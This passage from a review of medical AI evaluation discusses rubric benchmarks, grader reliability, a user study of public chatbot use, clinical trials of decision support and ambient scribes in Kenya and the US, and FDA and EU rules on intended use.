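| **Total out of 30** | | **20** | **20** | **22** |
| **Score** | | **67%** | **67%** | **73%** |

Replies A and B have the same score, although A leaves out the most important question. Reply C scores highest, even though it tells her that she doesn't need help, because its other points make up for the mistake. One remedy, which Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, is to cap the score of any reply that fails a critical safety criterion, however well it does on the others. The cap could be 30 per cent, for example.

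Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote five deliberately difficult scenarios with 184 criteria. The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of those essential for safety. More than half of the critical criteria were not met by any model tested.

A rubric is more informative when researchers report its parts separately. Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points overall, with 54.2 per cent for accuracy and 21.6 per cent for completeness. Where a rubric listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2 per cent of the overviews included it, a figure more useful than the total to a woman with a warning sign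 late in pregnancy.

A low rubric score doesn't necessarily mean bad medicine, however. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases. Doctors who answered 285 of the cases met an average of only 34 per cent of the criteria. Eleven leading models met between 39.6 and 52.1 per cent, even though a stricter automatic grader marked them and the researchers had removed cases that earlier models handled easily. Doctors presumably leave out much that a checklist includes, sometimes for good reason, so rubrics of this kind may reward thorough replies more than useful ones.

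### How reliable is the grader?

HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Agnoli and colleagues compared its decisions with doctors' decisions on the same replies. In a sample of 3,000, its agreement with doctors was 0.707 by the F1 measure, compared with 0.681 between doctors. The grader seems about as good as a doctor at this job, though doctors' agreement with each other is not high.

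Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors. Usually two doctors judged each item, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5 per cent of items. Differences in how strict the doctors were explain very little of this disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat.

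All those judgements concern 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of a HealthBench score depends on criteria that doctors wrote for individual questions, and good agreement on the general criteria doesn't guarantee good agreement on these. *MeditronFO* (2026) re-scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with other graders. One was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the question-specific criteria but stricter on the general ones, and its total was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's. A second grader's total was 16.3 points higher than OpenAI's, and 27.4 points higher on the hardest questions. Scores on the same benchmark are therefore not comparable when they come from different graders.

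### Coverage of medical work and women's health

HealthBench tests conversations, only one part of what a hospital might want from a model. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is broader. According to the review of 39 benchmarks, MedHELM covers 121 clinical tasks, which 29 clinicians validated, and tests models with 35 benchmarks, 18 of them new. Starting from a list of tasks makes gaps easier to see, which answers part of the objection to general benchmarks. But because there are fewer benchmarks than tasks, some benchmarks must represent several tasks, or some tasks must go untested.

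MedHELM also uses a panel of models as graders. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. Again, the models match the clinicians partly because the clinicians often disagree with each other.

*A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 96 questions, including 41 on obstetrics and gynaecology. Seventeen experts wrote the questions from the point of view of patients, clinicians or researchers. GPT-5, the best of the 13 models tested, passed 53.1 per cent, and the paper reports failure rates of about 60 per cent for current models.

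That figure is a poor measure of how often models fail women, because the benchmark includes only questions that a model had already answered wrongly. The experts put each of 345 questions to one randomly selected model, and the models answered 72.2 per cent correctly. (The paper also mentions 143 failures before a quality check, so the true percentage may be lower.) If GPT-5 answered 90 per cent of the questions left out of the benchmark correctly, it would score about 80 per cent on all 345.

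The marking may be too lenient, because a single evaluator failed an answer only if it repeated the exact error that the experts had found. An answer with a new and worse mistake would pass. The benchmark is best seen as a collection of known weak points. All the models struggled to recognise urgency, for instance, although only nine questions tested it.

Other work deals with languages that large benchmarks tend to neglect. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026) had gynaecologists rate answers about pregnancy for accuracy, completeness, relevance, coherence and fluency. Both the language of the question and the choice of model mattered. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), which covers Nepali, found that many accurate answers had shortcomings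 in safety or usability. Both studies assess more than accuracy, but they still assess only the models' replies.

### Which parts of a patient's experience can a rubric reach?

In Donabedian's terms, a rubric measures part of the process of care. It can reach anything that is visible in the words of a reply, including some things that matter to a patient's experience:

| Aspect of care | What a rubric can check | What requires other evidence |
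|---|---|---|
| Safety | The reply tells her to seek urgent care | Whether she went, and how soon staff saw her |
| Communication | The words are plain and the instructions clear | Whether she understood and remembered them |
| Being listened to | The reply responds to her worry and asks about it | Whether she felt heard |
| Autonomy | The reply sets out her options | Whether staff respected her choice |
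| Fairness | Replies are equally good in Somali and English | Which women never used the chatbot |

Even for the things a rubric can check, it matters who writes the criteria. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The doctors rated some models clearly higher than others, but the lay people rated them all about equally. For ChatGPT, the answers that doctors considered more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a checklist written by doctors could push developers towards replies that patients find hard to understand, and that patients' ratings alone would miss medical errors.

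New mothers could write some of the criteria and decide how many points each is worth. The rubric would then better measure what women want from a reply, but the grader would still be guessing how a particular woman would react to that reply.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when a person consults a model and then makes the decision. The Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in autumn 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

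Each participant imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

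The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which on average named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. In each of the three groups of people who used the same models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

People with chatbots made the right decision about where to seek care about as often as the control group, but using the chatbots made them worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming conditions correctly.

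The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and more details emerged later in only seven of those. Even when the model had named a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

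The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused on the word "pre-eclampsia", although it was not central to the scenario.

These failures would have been hard to predict from benchmarks. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario.

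Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people would do. When another language model played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people did. Simulated patients did not reliably do well on the same scenarios as real people. Their results also varied much too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

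The study is limited because its participants earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe them more carefully or, if frightened, less carefully. Naming the condition also matters less than choosing the right level of care. The models alone named conditions correctly about 95 per cent of the time but chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time, so perfect communication would have raised people's scores for choosing care from about 43 to 56 per cent.

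### Has this changed with newer models?

The three models in the Oxford study are now old, and newer ones are better at some of the things that went wrong. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, is better at asking for missing context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI had doctors write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors compared these with the models' replies, 3,500 in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the doctors' on every criterion. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the model's highest score in any category was 89.9 per cent.

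This is good evidence that the replies have improved. It doesn't show how much patients now gain from them, because doctors did the rating and nobody had to act on the advice. A model that asks better questions should miss less information at the start of a conversation, but a person may still ignore or misunderstand a correct suggestion at the end.

Some newer research focuses on the start of a consultation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that benchmarks give models cases already organized in medical terms, whereas patients arrive with a vague worry. It tests models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short extra instruction about this stage, and concludes that failures at first contact can be observed and changed. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, which randomly assigned 13,917 US users of the Fitbit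 app to five kinds of conversation about their symptoms, to test whether a model instructed to ask follow-up questions produces a better list of possible diagnoses than one that lets the user lead. Clinicians judged the lists, so the main result concerns diagnostic accuracy, not what users did next.

Repeating the Oxford design with a current model would show more than another benchmark score, and it could be done cheaply. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 43 to 53 per cent takes about 400 responses per group, by the rule of thumb used for the postnatal chatbot. If each participant gave one response and received the same payment as at Oxford, 800 participants would cost £1,800. A maternity service could recruit women who had recently given birth, use scenarios about headaches, bleeding and low mood, and add a few questions about whether the chatbot's replies were clear and respectful.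 Such a study could not test whether the chatbot improves health, because the symptoms would be imaginary.

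## What have trials found when they measured patients' outcomes and experience?

Language models have helped clinicians make fewer documented errors and seem to have made some clinicians less exhausted. There is much less evidence that patients benefit. A large randomised trial in Kenya found no clear effect on patients' recovery or satisfaction, and most trials of systems that write clinicians' notes have collected very little information from patients.

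### A decision aid in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. In January 2025 Penda introduced the current version of AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinical officer fills it in. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice to read. The clinical officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

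Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not. They call it a quality improvement study, but it was close to a randomised trial because Penda had randomly split the 106 clinicians into two groups within each of 15 clinics. Each patient's group depended on which clinician saw them. The study covered about 39,600 visits (the two groups add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849). OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse it.

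To measure errors, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results from March onwards. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

| Kind of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
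| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but about 61 per cent didn't answer. Of those who did, 3.8 per cent in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Errors clearly fell, but patients' reports of recovery did not clearly improve. One reason is that most primary care patients get better anyway. The doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet over 95 per cent of the patients who answered the phone felt better about a week later. Most of these errors can't have prevented a quick recovery, though some may have done harm that takes longer to appear.

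The study was also too small to detect a fall from 4.3 to 3.8 per cent. By the rule of thumb used for the postnatal chatbot, that would take about 25,000 answered calls per group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000.

A third possibility is that the doctors were partly rating the record rather than the care, as Donabedian warned. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where a longer note is most easily mistaken for a better consultation. But the doctors also found fewer inappropriate medicines, which is hard to explain by longer notes alone. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on an index where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

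Korom and colleagues also found that 7.9 per cent of patients who were prescribed an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care after the visit, compared with 12.3 per cent of those prescribed only appropriate ones. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming, but it fits the worry that patients may be content with care that is bad for them. A clinic that judged AI Consult by how many patients went elsewhere might have rated it lower for preventing unnecessary prescriptions.

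In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3 per cent with the tool, which could be due to chance. Managers then coached clinicians to use it and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved. The later reduction was about three times as large, so the improvement reflects the coaching as well as the model.

### The randomised trial that followed

A second study at Penda used patients' outcomes as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

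The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither group knew which patients had been treated with the tool's help. The researchers lost touch with about 1 per cent of patients, a much smaller share than in the earlier study.

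Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the tool group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. The trial randomised clinicians, so some clinics supplied many more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23 per cent of patients in the tool group and 8.6 per cent of the controls. If failures were more common for other reasons at clinics that supplied more patients to the tool group, the raw comparison would be biased against the tool. Adjustment is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and could still be due to chance, is weak evidence. In absolute terms, the result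 is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more.

Records improved again. Among the 2,000 that the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher with the tool. But there was no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or started treating it. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient, which is more than the $0.04 cost of running the model, but neither figure includes the cost of setting up and maintaining the system.

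Researchers interviewed 826 patients on the day of their visit about how satisfied they were. The median score was 4 in both groups, and 95 per cent of patients thought the consultation was about the right length. This is mildly reassuring, since a tool that interrupts clinicians could have made them seem distracted. But patients never saw the tool, so there was little reason to expect it to raise their satisfaction. Most scores were already 4 or 5, and same-day interviews may produce generous answers, as they seem to in maternity care.

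### Systems that write the visit note

An ambient scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note for the clinician to correct. The main aim is to save clinicians time, but patients might also benefit, because a clinician who isn't typing can look at them.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned them to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or their usual way of writing notes. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group. DAX cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. Doctors using either system reported somewhat less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Apart from one mild adverse event, the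 main results are all about doctors.

The UCLA researchers have since registered a trial on patients' experience. The registration, UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), describes a "critical evidence gap" on outcomes for patients. The researchers plan to use surveys that patients had already filled in after visits to the same doctors. These surveys cover the same four aspects of communication as the one Fenton and colleagues used, including whether the doctor listened carefully and showed respect. The registration was last edited in January 2026 and contains no results.

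This analysis may miss an effect, because doctors in the trial used their scribe in only about 30 per cent of visits. If a scribe raises the communication score by 5 points in the visits where the doctor uses it, the average across all visits rises by only 1.5 points. Detecting a 1.5-point rise takes about 11 times as many surveys as detecting a 5-point rise.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the design and some of the results of a 24-week trial in Wisconsin, in which all 66 clinicians eventually received an AI scribe, starting at randomly assigned times. According to a summary by Consultant360, a news site for clinicians, the scribe reduced exhaustion and cut documentation time by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. The effect on professional fulfilment was not statistically significant.

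The Wisconsin researchers invited 856 patients to be interviewed, and 20 took part. These patients described clinicians as more attentive, explanations as clearer and notes as easier to read. Such interviews can show how a scribe might help, but not how often it does, especially when only about 2 per cent of those invited took part. Almost all patients in the trial agreed to be recorded (22 declined), though patients may find it awkward to refuse their own doctor.

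Researchers have found stigmatising language in maternity notes. In Wisconsin, such language appeared in only 12 of 7,966 sampled notes. This is encouraging, but the absence of such language from a note doesn't show that the conversation was polite, especially when software wrote the note.

In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at a US academic medical centre tried two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, but the trial had no comparison group working without a scribe, so it is better evidence about which product clinicians prefer than about whether either reduces burnout.

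The Wisconsin trial shows why a control group matters, because the share of clinicians with high fulfilment rose from 25.8 to 41.5 per cent even though the scribe's estimated effect was not significant. In a before-and-after study, researchers would probably have attributed the whole rise to the scribe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* has that weaker design, and reports that burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent in 30 days. Clinicians in that study also reported paying more attention to patients, but their opinion of their own attentiveness is only a proxy for their patients' opinion of it.

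*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on attention. In this Singapore study, observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians. Eye contact took up 77.1 per cent of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6 per cent without it. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The study was not randomised, and only patients whose doctor had used the scribe filled in the survey, so there were no other patients' answers to compare with theirs.

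The evidence for clinicians is also unsettled. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that includes 13 studies of scribes, rates the certainty of its evidence as limited, partly because scribes could plausibly fail to reduce burnout in a new setting. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a review by University of Edinburgh researchers, which covered 27 papers and found little evidence on the risks of scribes despite their wide use.

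### AMIE with actors and with patients

AMIE, a research system from Google, interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Because it talks to patients directly, unlike AI Consult or a scribe, it makes sense to measure what they think of the conversation.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) compares a video version of AMIE with primary care doctors on video and with AMIE's text version. Actors played the patients and then rated each consultation. On a scale from 0 to 1:

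| What the actors rated | AMIE by video | AMIE by text | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being polite | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Making the patient feel at ease | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Listening | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Assessing the condition | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

AMIE's video version did about as well as the doctors on the first three. Its lead over them in assessing the condition equals 0.4 points on the original five-point scale and is only just statistically significant. Video put the actors more at ease than text did. Since the actors were rating the medium as well as the model, ratings of a text chatbot may not apply to a spoken one.

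Earlier studies tested AMIE, a conversational diagnostic AI, with actors, who are not ill and face no consequences if its advice is wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care clinic. Doctors thought highly of the conversations, and most patients would have been happy to use AMIE again. But patients tended to give lower ratings than the actors had, and their trust was consistently lower. The paper suggests that simulated consultations may have fundamental limitations for testing such systems.

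The patients' trust in AI rose after they used AMIE and stayed higher after they had seen their doctor. This is compatible with the lower ratings, which come from comparing patients with actors, while the rise in trust comes from comparing the same patients before and after. More trust in AMIE benefits patients only if its advice is sound, so a study of trust also needs to record how often patients accept wrong advice.

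### Replies written by a model

Hospitals have begun using language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' written questions. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. They tested separately how people react to the text of a reply and to knowing who wrote it.

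Each person read replies written by either GPT-3.5 or a doctor to imaginary messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Each reply was labelled as written by a computer or by a doctor, or had no label, regardless of who had actually written it, so some labels were false.

People rated the model's replies 0.30 points higher than doctors' replies for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But they were 0.13 points less satisfied when a reply was labelled as a computer's rather than a doctor's. If the two effects add up, a model's reply would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's when both are labelled honestly. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who wrote the reply, though their sample may have been too small to show it.

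By the same figures, patients would be most satisfied with a reply that a model writes and a doctor signs as their own. A hospital that cared only about satisfaction scores would therefore have a reason to mislead its patients. Cavalier and colleagues still favour disclosure, because patients have a right to know where their information comes from and the loss of satisfaction is small. The disclosure that most people ranked first was that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools".

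These results may not carry over to real messages. Doctors had checked the model's replies for accuracy, the messages were hypothetical, and the respondents were mostly well-educated volunteers. The model's replies also tended to be longer, which might account for some of the preference. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real clinics seldom used the drafts, nearly always edited those they did use, and did not consistently save time.

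### Pregnancy and the months after birth

None of the studies above was designed to test maternity care. Agweyu and colleagues excluded routine antenatal visits, and Korom and colleagues excluded routine checks of healthy babies. Pregnant women with other complaints could still take part in the earlier study, and one of its safety reports concerned a medicine that is unsafe in the first trimester, for which AI Consult did not suggest an alternative. A clinician also asked Penda to update the tool with current guidelines for pregnant women. One missed warning is little evidence of how often the tool fails in pregnancy, but it is a reason not to assume that results for fevers and coughs apply there.

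In trials of digital services for pregnant women, "chatbot" can refer to either a rule-based service or a language model. An older, rule-based service sends messages that people wrote in advance, choosing them by the week of pregnancy or by a keyword in the woman's question. A midwife can therefore read them all before the service starts. A language model writes a new answer each time, which may suit the question better but may also contain a mistake that nobody has caught.

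A trial of scheduled messages can show whether reminders help women attend appointments or recognise warning signs, but not whether a language model answers unexpected questions safely. If a service adds a model to its scheduled messages and researchers compare it with no service, any benefit might come entirely from the reminders. To isolate the model's effect, they would have to give both groups the same scheduled messages and only one group the model.

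### Which outcomes moved together?

The table covers the studies in working clinics. A dash means that the main results include no such measure.

| Study | Staff and the process of care | Patients' health | Patients' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, first study | Fewer errors in the records | No clear change | No clear change in seeking care elsewhere |
| AI Consult, second study | Better records and treatment plans | No clear change | No change in satisfaction |
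| Scribes at UCLA | Less exhaustion; one of two scribes saved time | – | Analysis registered |
| Scribe in Wisconsin | Less exhaustion and less time on notes | – | 20 favourable interviews |
| Two scribes compared | Lower burnout scores with both | – | – |
| Scribe in Singapore | Less time on notes, more eye contact | – | 39 mostly favourable surveys |

Every study found some improvement in the process measures in the first column. The two that measured health found no clear change in health, so the studies have not yet shown that better process benefits patients. It may still do so, since the adjusted results of the second Kenyan study lean towards a benefit. The scribe studies can't show whether rested doctors give better care, because none has reported both how rested the doctors were and how good their care was for a comparison group.

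Researchers have also asked fairly general questions about patients' experience. The measures of satisfaction in Nairobi and attentiveness in Singapore are useful, but neither shows whether patients took part in decisions or whether staff took their worries seriously. The four questions in the UCLA analysis come closer to showing this.

The table has gaps partly because researchers measure what is convenient, as with predicting postpartum depression. The record system logs how long a doctor spends on a note, and researchers can email a survey to the doctors in a trial. Measuring patients' health requires follow-up, which at Penda meant two rounds of phone calls and a panel of doctors.

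### Why trials lag behind the models

The University of Birmingham, which helped run the second Penda study, describes it as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes (*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). The researchers needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national research commission, as well as consent from clinicians and patients.

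Recruitment took 12 weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards. The journal received the paper in December 2025 and accepted it in June 2026, almost 11 months after the last patient enrolled. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Instant. Products can also change during a trial. Afshar and Baumann warn that the company controls the scribe, and that there is no guarantee it works the same way in week 15 as in week 2.

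A trial of an old model can still be useful, particularly if the model was not the main obstacle. In the second Penda study, the panel judged 92 per cent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5 per cent. A newer model might give better advice and still have little effect if clinicians act on only part of it.

The size of a trial limits what it can detect. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent. To detect a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, with their allowance for patients sharing clinicians, they would have needed roughly 16,500 patients per group, more than three times as many as they had. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

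Rare harms are even harder to detect. The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among its 4,693 patients. When no events occur among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval), which here is about one in 1,560. At that rate, about 250 people would be harmed across the 400,000 visits that Penda handles each year.

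Short follow-up can also hide benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she had missed it, the baby might still have seemed well when the researchers phoned two weeks later. A two-week follow-up could also miss postpartum depression, which can begin months after the birth.

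## How should the scope of an evaluation be stated?

A statement of scope should name the users, the patients, the language, the task, the version of the product and what the researchers compared it with. It should also list the outcomes they measured and the important ones they did not. Regulators already require much of this information from companies that sell medical devices, and reporting guidelines for researchers include it too. But the regulators' requirements largely do not apply to a general chatbot whose developer declares no medical purpose, even though many people ask it about their health.

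### Intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, defines intended use as the general purpose of the product, meaning the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of intent can come from what a company says and how it designs and distributes the product.

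Regulators start from intended use because the same technology can be harmless in one role and dangerous in another. In one of the FDA's examples, the same foundation model supports a program that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The FDA decides how much evidence it wants based on risk, which depends largely on the intended use. The lowest-risk devices generally need no review before sale, while high-risk ones need full approval.

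A precise intended use also makes it clear what to test. In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for adults aged 22 or over who had been diagnosed with major depression and were not in therapy. It then asked what would change if the company relaxed these limits, first by selling the chatbot without a prescription, then by letting it diagnose people, and then by covering several conditions related to sadness. It also asked about children and adolescents.

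The advisers' answers depended on the limits set on the chatbot's use. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they were more comfortable with a chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They thought trials might have to show that a chatbot working alone performs as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted separate development for each age group. They agreed that developers should choose outcomes, including patients' own reports, to suit the intended use. A claim that the chatbot "treats depression" would have covered most of these uses without distinguishing them.

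Generative models can produce output outside their intended use. FDA describes a simple app, which it considers low-risk, where a user enters a herb and a drug and sees whether the literature reports an interaction. A generative version with the same stated purpose might tell the user to take a different combination, which is treatment advice. A program that summarises patient visits might also add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

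### Chatbots with no declared medical purpose

According to FDA's 2024 briefing, foundation models generally have no specific medical intended use, but a product built on one can still be a medical device. The devices FDA focuses on include software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation based on their own details.

US law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

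- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely mainly on them.

The exemption does not cover software for patients. A program that suggests possible causes of a headache to a midwife might therefore qualify, but not if it makes the same suggestions to the patient.

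As written, this seems to make any chatbot a medical device if it tells a woman that her blurred vision is probably pre-eclampsia. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. Whether a chatbot counts as a device depends largely on how much weight a company's disclaimer is given. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", although users can upload their health records to it.

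The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that the disclaimer is not enough. The FDA can also consider a product's design and how customers actually use it, and a company that knows people want diagnoses but doesn't stop its product from giving them has arguably designed it for that use. This is a plausible reading of the definition, but it might also cover search engines, since their owners know that people look up symptoms. The article responds that a chatbot tailors its replies to a user's own records, which makes the replies seem more like advice.

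FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, does not resolve this. It is not guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that it leaves open which generative functions count as devices at all. FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

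The paper suggests judging the risk of a function that is a device by how strongly it directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. A conversation can start as general information and gradually turn into instructions, so testing single replies could miss the riskiest part.

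FDA has authorised few, if any, generative products. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorised any. Innolitics disagrees, citing UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be over what counts as generative, because Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol.

European law uses a similar idea. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device's "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. The preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in health care. A general chatbot sold without medical claims therefore normally falls outside the regulation. This definition relies more on the manufacturer's statements than the American one does, so it is probably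 harder to argue that a product is a medical device because people use it as one. The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, but this disclosure does not prevent bad advice.

### TRIPOD-LLM, CHART and DECIDE-AI

Researchers can use three guidelines to state their scope clearly, whether or not a product is a device. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction models to studies of language models. CHART (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early, small-scale studies in which clinicians use an AI system to help make decisions about real patients.

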